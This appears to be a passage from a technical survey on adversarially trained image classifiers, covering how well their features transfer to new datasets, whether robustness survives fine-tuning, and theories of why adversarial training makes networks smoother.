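Another way to judge a representation is to use it for a different task. Training a large network from scratch takes many labelled images, so practitioners often adapt a network already trained on ImageNet to their own dataset, which is called transfer learning. In many tests, adversarially trained networks transfer better than standard ones, even though adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better.

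Fixed-feature transfer freezes a trained network's weights and replaces its final classifier with a new linear one trained on the new task. Accuracy then depends on how well the existing features separate the new classes. Full-network fine-tuning starts from the same weights but updates all of them, so the network can replace features that don't suit the new task. Fixed-feature results are therefore more direct evidence about the original representation.

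### Twelve datasets

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and robust versions of four architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two ResNet-50 variants with layers two and four times as wide. They trained the robust versions at ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 5. For each of 12 datasets, they used a grid search to choose the best architecture, training settings and, for robust networks, radius. They then averaged ten new runs with different random seeds, so that a lucky run in the search could not decide the result.

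| Dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Food-101 | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
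| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |

With fixed features, the robust networks had the higher average on every dataset, but the gain ranged from 21 points on CIFAR-100 to less than 0.3 on flowers, pets and textures. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference, leaving the robust networks 0.5 to 3 points ahead on eight datasets and within 0.2 points of the standard networks on the other four. In the fixed-feature tests, Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let the network update the averages it uses to normalise its activations, so the features were not completely fixed.

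Much of the fixed-feature gain outside CIFAR comes from the widest architecture, whose ordinary version transferred surprisingly badly. On Food-101, the ordinary version scored 65.04%, while the same architecture adversarially trained at a radius of 0.01 scored 69.26%. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. The two models also had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, at 77.91% and 78.02% respectively. Robustness to such a small perturbation is unlikely to explain the four-point gain on Food-101, so the two training runs may have differed in some other way.

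Looking only at ResNet-50 avoids this problem. Its best robust version still gained 15 points on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100, 4.6 on aircraft and 2.8 on cars. But the gain was only 0.5 points on Food-101, 0.3 on Caltech-256 and 0.1 on SUN397. These figures compare the best of nine robust networks with one ordinary network, so gains of a few tenths of a point could come from selection alone.

Salman and colleagues also used robust ResNet-50s as the starting point for systems that locate objects in an image (object detection) or trace their outlines (instance segmentation). The best robust starting point beat the ordinary one on detection in PASCAL VOC and COCO, and on segmentation in COCO. The comparison was again uneven, because on VOC the best of twelve robust networks was compared with a single ordinary one. On COCO detection, the best robust network did marginally worse than a slightly different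 ordinary ResNet-50, for which the software's default settings had been tuned.

### Separating accuracy from robustness

Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness at the expense of accuracy. If so, ImageNet accuracy should predict transfer well among networks with the same robustness level. They tested this by training six further architectures, once normally and once adversarially with an ℓ2 radius of 3, and fine-tuning all the networks on CIFAR-10. A linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variance in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the robust networks and 79% among the ordinary ones.

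The pattern is less consistent on other datasets. R² was lower for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones on Caltech-101 (0.83 vs. 0.94), cars (0.79 vs. 0.91), pets (0.72 vs. 0.87) and flowers (0.38 vs. 0.44). With six networks in each group, one poor result can change these numbers a lot. Still, more accurate robust networks generally transferred better, which is the proposal's main requirement.

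In the same experiment, the benefit depended heavily on the dataset. At radius 3, all six robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the other five datasets tested, the robust network did worse in 29 of 30 comparisons, so a radius that helps on CIFAR is usually too large elsewhere.

Widening a ResNet-50 also seemed to improve transfer in robust networks, but it brought little or no improvement in ordinary ones. With fixed features on CIFAR-10, the three widths scored 79.61%, 81.31% and 79.81% after ordinary training, and 94.77%, 95.12% and 95.53% after adversarial training at radius 3. The apparent decline in ordinary networks depends on the same widest network that transferred badly above, so it would be useful to repeat the test with fresh training runs.

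### Image resolution

Salman and colleagues found that the best training radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. They suggest that the best radius is smaller when finer details separate the classes. For example, suppose one pixel determines the class, with value 0 for one class and δ for the other. A network trained to ignore all changes smaller than ε cannot use that pixel if δ is less than ε.

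Resolution affects this comparison because CIFAR images must be enlarged for an ImageNet network. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image eightfold in each dimension turns each pixel into a block of about 8 × 8, so a difference of δ in one pixel becomes an ℓ2 distance of about 8δ. The classes therefore move further apart, while the network's training radius stays the same.

Salman and colleagues tested the idea by shrinking the images in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 and scaling them back up. The table shows fixed-feature accuracy for ResNet-50.

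| Dataset | Original images, standard | Original images, robust (radius 3) | Shrunk images, standard | Shrunk images, robust (radius 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 79.63% | 94.81% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 39.32% | 15.87% | 28.59% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 37.10% | 13.85% | 22.98% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 75.42% | 42.73% | 59.79% |
| Food-101 | 65.49% | 58.90% | 36.46% | 46.45% |
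| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |

On birds, the robust network was 11 points worse with the original images and 9 points better with the shrunk ones. Food, pets and Caltech-256 show the same reversal. Both tests used the same classes and networks, so low resolution probably explains much of the robust network's large advantage on CIFAR.

Salman and colleagues treat the result as support for their account of fine detail, though not as proof. Shrinking an image also removes its high spatial frequencies, on which ordinary networks rely more than robust ones do. An ordinary network could therefore fail on blurred images because it lacks its usual cues, whatever the distance between the classes, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the shrunk images, most of the gap disappeared. On Food-101, the ordinary network scored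 75.83% and the robust one 75.76%. An ordinary network can thus learn to classify blurred images if training can change its features.

### Small datasets and a preference for shapes

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) studied how the advantage depends on the amount of data and training. They started from four ImageNet ResNet-50s, one ordinary and three robust, and fine-tuned 14,400 copies on random subsets of six datasets. They updated only the final classifier in some copies, and also updated one, three or nine of the preceding convolutional blocks in others.

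The best robust network, trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, was more accurate than the ordinary one on all six datasets when fine-tuning updated three blocks. The gap was widest with few training images. The robust network also learned faster, and led on every dataset after 11 epochs (passes through the data) on 3,200 images. Adversarial pretraining takes much more compute than ordinary pretraining, but fine-tuning takes the same amount for both.

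The gains were largest on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Utrera and colleagues attribute this to the images being so unlike those in ImageNet. But both datasets, like CIFAR, consist of tiny images, so resolution may again explain some of the benefit. Utrera and colleagues also found that transfer to CIFAR worked best with a smaller training radius than transfer to their other datasets, while Salman and colleagues found that it worked best with a larger one. The two results are compatible, since Salman and colleagues compared CIFAR mostly with datasets of detailed photographs.

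Both groups considered whether robust networks transfer well because they rely more on shape than on texture. They used Stylized ImageNet, in which an algorithm repaints each photograph in the style of a painting, keeping the shapes but replacing the textures. On these images, Utrera and colleagues' robust network scored 20.1% and the ordinary one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on the stylized images, they scored 64.2% and 36.1%. The robust network was also more accurate on blurred and low-resolution versions of Caltech-101.

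However, a preference for shape does not seem to be enough. On every dataset Salman and colleagues tried, their robust networks transferred better than a network trained on Stylized ImageNet to ignore texture. Ignoring texture also doesn't provide much robustness. Utrera and colleagues found that adding stylised images to ordinary training raised accuracy under a three-step PGD attack at radius 3/16 from 34.7% to 38.5%, and training on stylised images alone lowered it to 25.5%.

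Utrera and colleagues examined what the transferred features respond to using influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for a given test image. When they fine-tuned networks on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the influential training images in the robust network shared more recognisable content with the test image. They argue that this partly explains the better transfer. The finding fits with the recoverable images described earlier, but it comes from comparing two finished networks, so the resemblance could be a by-product of whatever makes the features transfer well.

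### A theory of better transfer

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, proved that adversarial training can improve transfer in a simple linear model. The model has T source tasks, each with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input in task t is

x = y·μₜ + noise, with μₜ = B·aₜ

Here x has p coordinates, but the vectors μₜ all lie in the same subspace, given by the matrix B, whose dimension r is much smaller than p. The vector aₜ differs from task to task, and its length measures the signal's strength relative to the noise. The learner estimates one direction βₜ, of length at most 1, for each source task. It then uses the r main directions among these estimates as its representation and fits only a small classifier for the new task.

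Let mₜ be the average of y·x over the training inputs of task t, which estimates μₜ. Ordinary training in this model minimises −βₜ·mₜ, so βₜ points along mₜ. An ℓ2 attack of radius ε changes the loss to

−βₜ·mₜ + ε‖βₜ‖₂

The best βₜ is the same as before if mₜ is longer than ε, and zero if it is shorter. Adversarial training therefore removes the tasks with weak signals, whose estimated directions are mostly noise, and the learner builds the representation from the strong ones. The classifiers for the weak tasks become useless, but the shared representation improves. This resembles the lower ImageNet accuracy and better transfer of robust models.

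An ℓ∞ attack instead adds the penalty ε‖βₜ‖₁, which sets βₜ to zero in every coordinate where mₜ is smaller than ε. This removes individual coordinates rather than whole tasks, which helps when each μₜ has few nonzero coordinates.

With n training inputs per task, the main term in the error of the representation learned by ordinary training is at most of order r√(p/(nT)). Training against ℓ2 attacks divides this bound by the signal strength of the strong tasks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks replaces p with s², where s is roughly the number of nonzero coordinates in each μₜ, but adds a logarithmic factor. These are upper bounds, so they do not by themselves prove that ordinary training does worse. Deng and colleagues also proved that if signal strengths are similar and the μₜ are not sparse, ordinary training is already close to the best possible rate, so adversarial training offers essentially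 no improvement.

The ℓ2 result requires a substantial share of strong tasks that together cover all r directions, and a radius between the weak and strong signals. No one has shown that ImageNet, a single task with 1,000 classes, meets conditions like these. The benefit in the model also comes from discarding weak signals, which a learner could do without any attack. The theory assumes that r is a fixed property of the data and is the same for both kinds of training, so it does not address whether adversarial training lowers the dimension of learned features. Terzi and colleagues offer a different explanation for better transfer, based on the loss of effective information discussed earlier.

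Deng and colleagues confirmed experimentally that adversarial training helps when source data are scarce, but they did not test these assumptions. When they trained on a tenth of ImageNet, adversarial training at ℓ2 radius 1 raised transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 82.8%. Adding the remaining images, labelled by a network trained on that tenth, raised accuracy to 78.8% without adversarial training and 87.8% with it, so the extra data and the adversarial training each contributed.

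### Does robustness survive transfer?

All the accuracies above are for clean images, except those from Utrera and colleagues' PGD test. Starting from a robust model can make a network more accurate on a new task without making it resistant to attacks on that task.

Freezing the features should preserve some resistance to adversarial perturbations, because the representation's smoothness does not change. But smoothness protects a decision only if the margin is large enough, and the margin now depends on the new classifier. Fine-tuning on clean images does not constrain the representation to stay smooth. In earlier work cited by Utrera and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues found that robust networks lost more of their robustness as more layers were fine-tuned.

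In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, robustness does transfer without further adversarial training. <br>

This 2026 paper studies a simplified transformer pretrained adversarially on a family of classification tasks. The model adapts to a new task by reading labelled examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. With enough layers and examples, it approaches the lowest possible error under attack on every task in the family, including tasks absent from pretraining. It needs more examples than it would for clean accuracy alone. Because the weights never change, the result does not apply to fine-tuning.

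Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested how well fine-tuned networks resist common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, rather than adversarial attacks. They took four of Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50s, with ℓ2 radii from 0.1 to 5, and fine-tuned them to detect objects in COCO and to label every pixel of the scenes in the ADE20K dataset. The network with radius 0.1 had been the most robust to corruption on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning it lost the largest share of its performance under corruption on both new tasks.

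Yamada and Otani's results support the claim that robustness to corruption on ImageNet does not predict robustness to corruption after fine-tuning. They conclude more broadly that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer. However, networks trained at larger radii lost a smaller share of their performance on the new tasks, though they also started from lower clean performance. The experiment did not include adversarial attacks, so it cannot show whether adversarial robustness survived.

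Architecture made a large difference in their other tests. With the pretrained weights frozen, noise reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's score on ADE20K by 49%, but a similarly sized Swin transformer's by only 14%, even though the Swin model had no robust training. Swin is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine.

Later studies attacked fine-tuned networks, but mostly ones with ordinary pretraining. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked an ordinary vision transformer through seven methods of fine-tuning. With most methods on Caltech-256, accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ radius 1/255 rose to about 25% after 400 fine-tuning steps, then fell to about 10% as clean accuracy levelled off near 90%. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to non-robust features learned from the new data. *Systematic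 Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026), a smaller study of ordinary convolutional networks, found that the most robust architecture varied with the dataset.

### Newer backbones

The Salman, Utrera and Deng papers all used convolutional networks trained on labelled ImageNet images. Many practitioners now start from vision transformers, CLIP models (which learn to match images with captions) or self-supervised models (which learn from images without labels). A brief search found no study that repeats the clean-accuracy comparison with matched ordinary and adversarially trained versions of any of these models.

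The closest study, *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), compared ordinary and robust pretrained models, including vision transformers, but also used adversarial training for the fine-tuning. With a constant ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, an ordinary vision transformer reached only 6.4% clean accuracy on aircraft, while a robust one reached 63.0%. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the attack delayed learning of the new task, so they started with clean images and gradually raised the radius, which gave the results below.

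| Architecture and dataset | Ordinary start, clean | Ordinary start, attacked | Robust start, clean | Robust start, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Aircraft | 58.60% | 13.20% | 63.50% | 34.80% |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-256 | 78.73% | 41.69% | 82.22% | 57.93% |
| ConvNeXt, Aircraft | 78.40% | 38.00% | 80.20% | 49.70% |
| ConvNeXt, Caltech-256 | 89.41% | 61.45% | 87.92% | 66.89% |
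| ResNet-50, Aircraft | 53.10% | 11.10% | 66.50% | 36.20% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 76.55% | 34.74% | 75.49% | 47.60% |

Starting from a robust model gave higher accuracy under attack in every row. Its effect on clean accuracy was mixed, and was slightly negative on Caltech-256 for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. These figures don't show how the same networks would compare after ordinary fine-tuning. The networks are also public models, so they may differ in more than adversarial training. The gradual schedule also helped ordinary CLIP models, but Ngnawé and colleagues had no robust CLIP models to compare them with.

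*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised training methods with ordinary supervised training. None of the models were adversarially trained. With fixed features, the most robust method, MoCo v3, averaged 80.5% accuracy on clean images from the new datasets and 40.3% under attack. The supervised network averaged 74.6% and 31.2%. The difference in robustness narrowed considerably after fine-tuning.

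Six of the seven self-supervised networks beat the supervised one by four to six points of clean accuracy in fixed-feature transfer, although all seven were less accurate on ImageNet. An ordinary supervised ResNet-50 is therefore a fairly weak baseline for this kind of transfer. Adversarial training might add to the benefit of self-supervision. But the two might instead improve the same features, and then much of the advantage that Salman and colleagues measured would disappear against a stronger baseline.

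## Theory of the training objective: why it makes features smoother

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst perturbed version of each image. The objective has no explicit penalty on gradients or Jacobians, but a short calculation shows why minimising it should make a network smoother near its training images.

### From a linear classifier to the Jacobian

Take a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, that predicts the sign of w·x. Its margin on an image is y(w·x). As with the linear feature described earlier, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower this by ε‖w‖₁. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving the image along w, which lowers it by ε‖w‖₂. In general, Hölder's inequality limits the drop to ε times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, and an attacker can always reach that limit. The worst-case margin is therefore

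y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\*

With the logistic loss, adversarial training of this classifier minimises exactly

log( 1 + exp( −y(w·x) + ε‖w‖\* ) )

Because the penalty on ‖w‖\* sits inside the loss, the objective favours a large margin relative to the dual norm, not simply small weights. If an image is further than ε from the boundary, scaling up all the weights still lowers its loss.

For a deep network, the change in the outputs is approximately J(x)δ when δ is small. The largest change an attacker can cause, measured in an ℓq norm, is

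max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖J(x)δ‖_q = ε‖J(x)‖ₚ,q

where ‖J(x)‖ₚ,q is the operator norm. If both norms are ℓ2, this is the Jacobian's largest singular value. The singular value decomposition writes J as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the σ's in decreasing order. A perturbation εvᵢ moves the outputs by εσᵢ, so the attacker does best with v₁.

The network cannot avoid the penalty by making every Jacobian zero, because its outputs still have to differ between classes. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) trained a network with PGD on 1,000 MNIST digits and added a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. The Jacobians grew during training when the added penalty was weak. Only a strong penalty drove them to zero, and classifiers with zero Jacobians perform worse.

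### The operator-norm theorem

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, made this connection precise. They consider training that adds a second term to the ordinary loss: the largest change in the outputs that PGD finds within an ℓp radius of ε. They proved that this is equivalent to penalising ‖J(x)‖ₚ,q at each training image, under three conditions:

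- The network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, throughout the radius. A network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, divides pixel space into regions where the same units are active, and it is linear within each one. The whole ball around the image must fit inside one region.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, where p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.
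- The step size goes to infinity, so that each PGD step replaces the previous perturbation instead of adjusting it.

The proof compares PGD with the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value. The power method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales it, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ² before rescaling. If σ₁ is 3 and σ₂ is 1, the ratio of the v₁ component to the v₂ component grows ninefold each round. A PGD step works similarly, because the forward pass computes how the perturbation changes the outputs and the backward pass multiplies by Jᵀ. Given the first two conditions, the worst change equals ε‖J(x)‖ₚ,q by definition. The infinite step size makes the two procedures match step by step.

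Standard adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly. Mądry and colleagues used steps a quarter of the radius. The usual loss is cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. PGD therefore pushes the outputs towards wrong classes rather than as far as they can move. A perturbation that raised every class score equally could move the outputs a long way without affecting the loss, so training does not push the network to suppress it.

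The linearity condition also fails, but it is a good approximation for a network that has finished adversarial training. Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured how far its representation departed from the linear prediction as they moved away from test images. The adversarially trained network stayed close to linear up to the training radius, even in adversarial directions, while the ordinary network did not. The approximation is much worse at the start of adversarial training, before training has made the network more linear.

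They also trained networks with a penalty on the largest singular value, choosing its strength to match the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy. Both methods greatly reduced the singular values of the representation's Jacobian. The two networks were about equally accurate under a ten-step PGD attack, and the comparison gave the same result with a wide residual network. Increasing smoothness directly therefore also increased robustness to this attack, though a stronger attack could still reveal a difference between the two methods.

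### Why the largest singular value matters

Penalising the Frobenius norm is a weaker defence because this norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. The table compares two Jacobians, each with 100 nonzero singular values, for images with 3,072 pixel values.

| | All 100 equal to 1 | One of 3, ninety-nine of about 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 |
| Typical response to a random perturbation of length ε | 0.18ε | 0.18ε |
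| Response to the worst perturbation of length ε | ε | 3ε |
| Participation ratio of the squared singular values | 100 | 61 |

The Frobenius penalty is the same for both Jacobians, although the second is three times as sensitive to attack. Training could reduce the second's penalty by lowering its largest singular value from 3 to 1. But shrinking the other ninety-nine from 0.96 to 0.92 would reduce the penalty just as much and leave the worst-case sensitivity at 3.

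How much the two norms can differ depends on the size of the layer. A CIFAR-10 network has ten outputs, so the Frobenius norm of its output Jacobian is at most √10, or about 3.2, times the operator norm. For a representation with 2,048 activations, the ratio can reach 45.

The more robust Jacobian has the higher effective dimensionality, measured by participation ratio (last row of the table), because suppressing only the most sensitive direction evens out the spectrum. The Jacobian describes responses to small changes in one image, so its dimensionality is different from that of a layer's activations across many images. Still, this derivation does not imply that smoother networks should be lower-dimensional.

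Penalizing only the worst direction might also move the sensitivity elsewhere. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues that a network must keep some sensitivity to any detail that helps predict the label, so PGD training shifts sensitivity from the adversarial direction into others. But it also reports that total sensitivity can fall a great deal in trained networks, which agrees with Roth and colleagues' measurements.

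### Curvature

A small gradient at an image gives little protection if the gradient grows rapidly nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, added this effect by approximating the loss to second order:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, both with respect to the pixels. The Hessian whose effective dimension was defined earlier is a different one, taken with respect to the weights.

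Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, and c the increase in loss that would change the predicted label. A perturbation of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². Setting this equal to c and solving for α gives the shortest perturbation that could possibly succeed:

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.2 when ν = 40. The bound is exact if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and this direction was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. For random directions it would be about 0.02.

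Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this fine-tuning sharply reduced the curvature of a ResNet-18. Lower curvature also made a single gradient step nearly as effective an attack as twenty PGD steps. At ℓ∞ radius 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under a single step and 0.2% under twenty, because the gradient changed as the attack moved the input. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

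To test whether low curvature causes robustness, they fine-tuned ordinary networks on clean images with a penalty on

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is the normalised sign of the gradient and h is a small distance. The penalty, which they call CURE, measures how much the gradient changes over a short step in a direction of high curvature. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with the attack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

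| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%, so the penalty had not simply hidden the gradients. These tests predate AutoAttack.

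Low curvature alone should not make a network robust, since a steep but perfectly linear loss is easy to attack. But if an image has both a low classification loss and low curvature around it, the gradient there must be small. This is because cross-entropy is never negative, so if its curvature is at most ν over a wide enough neighbourhood of the image, then ‖g‖² ≤ 2νℓ, where ℓ is the loss at the image and g is its gradient.

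*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the idea by calculating a bound on a whole network's curvature from its layers, which can serve as a training penalty. Curvature also affects how well robustness carries over to new images. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy often falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent this drop.

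### Feature purification

The derivations so far concern the network's outputs or its loss. The outputs are a matrix W times the representation, so their Jacobian is W times the representation's Jacobian. If W ignores the directions in which the features vary most, the outputs can be smooth even when the features are not. The training objective allows this, so only measurements such as those by Roth and colleagues show that the features also become smoother.

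Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a theory of what happens to the features. They assume that each image is a sparse combination of patterns,

x = Mz + noise

where the columns M₁, …, M_d are perpendicular patterns of length 1. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, and the nonzero ones are at least 1/√k in size. The label is the sign of w\*·z, where every entry of w\* has a similar magnitude. They then study a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent.

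After ordinary training, many of the hidden units have weights of roughly this form, up to scale:

wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ w\*ⱼ′ Mⱼ′

Each of these units has learned one pattern, plus a little of all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture. With d = 10,000 and k = 28, each pattern in the mixture has a coefficient of only about 0.003. A natural image of length 1 contains few patterns, so the mixture responds to it by about 0.003. A perturbation of length 1 along the mixture contains all 10,000 patterns, and the response is about 0.28, a hundred times larger. The same mixture is present in many units, so their shifts add up in the output. (These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

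The mixture builds up because each gradient step adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the patterns, weighted by w\*, correlates with the label. The mixture has almost no effect on natural images, so ordinary training does not remove it, even with infinitely many training images. It raises the loss on perturbed images, so adversarial training removes it.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that starting adversarial training from the ordinary network makes it robust while changing its weights very little. As d grows, the squared change shrinks toward zero relative to the weights' total squared length. The trained network resists every perturbation within the radius, even if training uses only a single-step attack. Its robustness also depends on the units' thresholds, which cut off weak responses. In this model, perturbations of length about 1/√d (0.01 in the example)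 defeat any linear classifier, while a network with suitable thresholds can resist perturbations almost as long as 1/√k (0.19).

The proved gain in radius is modest, because the radius that defeats the ordinary network and the radius that the adversarially trained one withstands are both close to 1/√k, and their ratio grows only as a small power of k.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the main prediction. In AlexNet (an early convolutional network) and ResNet-34, most units' weights pointed in similar directions before and after adversarial training, but in very different directions from their random starting values. For ResNet-34, this modest change raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42% and lowered clean accuracy from over 80% to over 65%. Pictures of the deeper features also became cleaner, changing from a mixture of patterns to a single recognisable one. However, natural images have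 more structure than sparse combinations of perpendicular patterns, and Allen-Zhu and Li expect real mixtures to have further structure too.

### Does training for smoothness produce robustness?

If adversarial training works mainly by reducing gradients, penalising gradients on clean images should work almost as well. To first order, the worst loss within an ℓ∞ radius is

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with a weighted version of this sum, using only unperturbed images. Each training step took about 63% as long as one in adversarial training with three PGD steps. They tested the network with AutoAttack.

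| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at radius 4/255 and nearly all of it at 1/255. A first-order approximation should become less accurate as the radius grows, which would explain the larger gap at 4/255, but the adversarially trained network may also have had an advantage there because it was trained at that radius.

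Earlier gradient penalties had worked much less well. In Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues' comparison, one such penalty reached only about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Roth and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this, because one gradient is like a single round of the power method, which may not find the most sensitive direction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the activation function. They trained ResNet-50s that differed only in their activation function, which was either ReLU or one of two smooth alternatives, GeLU and SiLU.

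| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

A ReLU network's Jacobian jumps at the boundaries between its linear regions. The derivative of the penalty doesn't capture those jumps, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reduce the penalty. The collapse in clean accuracy shows that training failed, because gradient masking alone would have left clean accuracy high.

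Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid computing gradients with respect to the image. They take the change that ReLU makes at each hidden layer and pass it through the remaining layers without their activation functions. This gives a few directions in which the outputs are likely to be sensitive, and training penalises the network if a shift along one of them changes its prediction. On MNIST, the method matched 40-step PGD training for ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, and three-step training up to 2%. It fell behind at larger radii, which is expected because it relies on a single linear region.

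### Penalising the features directly

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, ask what a representation needs if someone will later train a new classifier on it. Let Φ(x) be the representation, and let a linear classifier compare classes c and k by the score (W_c − W_k)·Φ(x). To change the decision from c to k, an attacker must move the representation by at least this score divided by ‖W_c − W_k‖. If the representation moves by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, the perturbation must have length at least

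(W_c − W_k)·Φ(x) / ( ‖W_c − W_k‖ · L )

The new classifier determines the W's, but pretraining can reduce L. Calculating L takes a lot of computation, so the method penalises the squared largest singular value of every layer's weights except the final classifier's. This limits how fast the features can change as an image changes, whereas penalties on the activation covariance affect how features vary across images.

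Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Every version reached about 96% clean accuracy, but adding the penalty during pretraining substantially increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced that distance. Smoother pretrained features can therefore make a network more robust on a new task, even after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was small for a self-supervised ResNet-18, and came mostly from the images that had been easiest to attack. They did not compare their method with adversarial training. They measured distances with an attack that uses only the network's predictions, so the true distances may be shorter.

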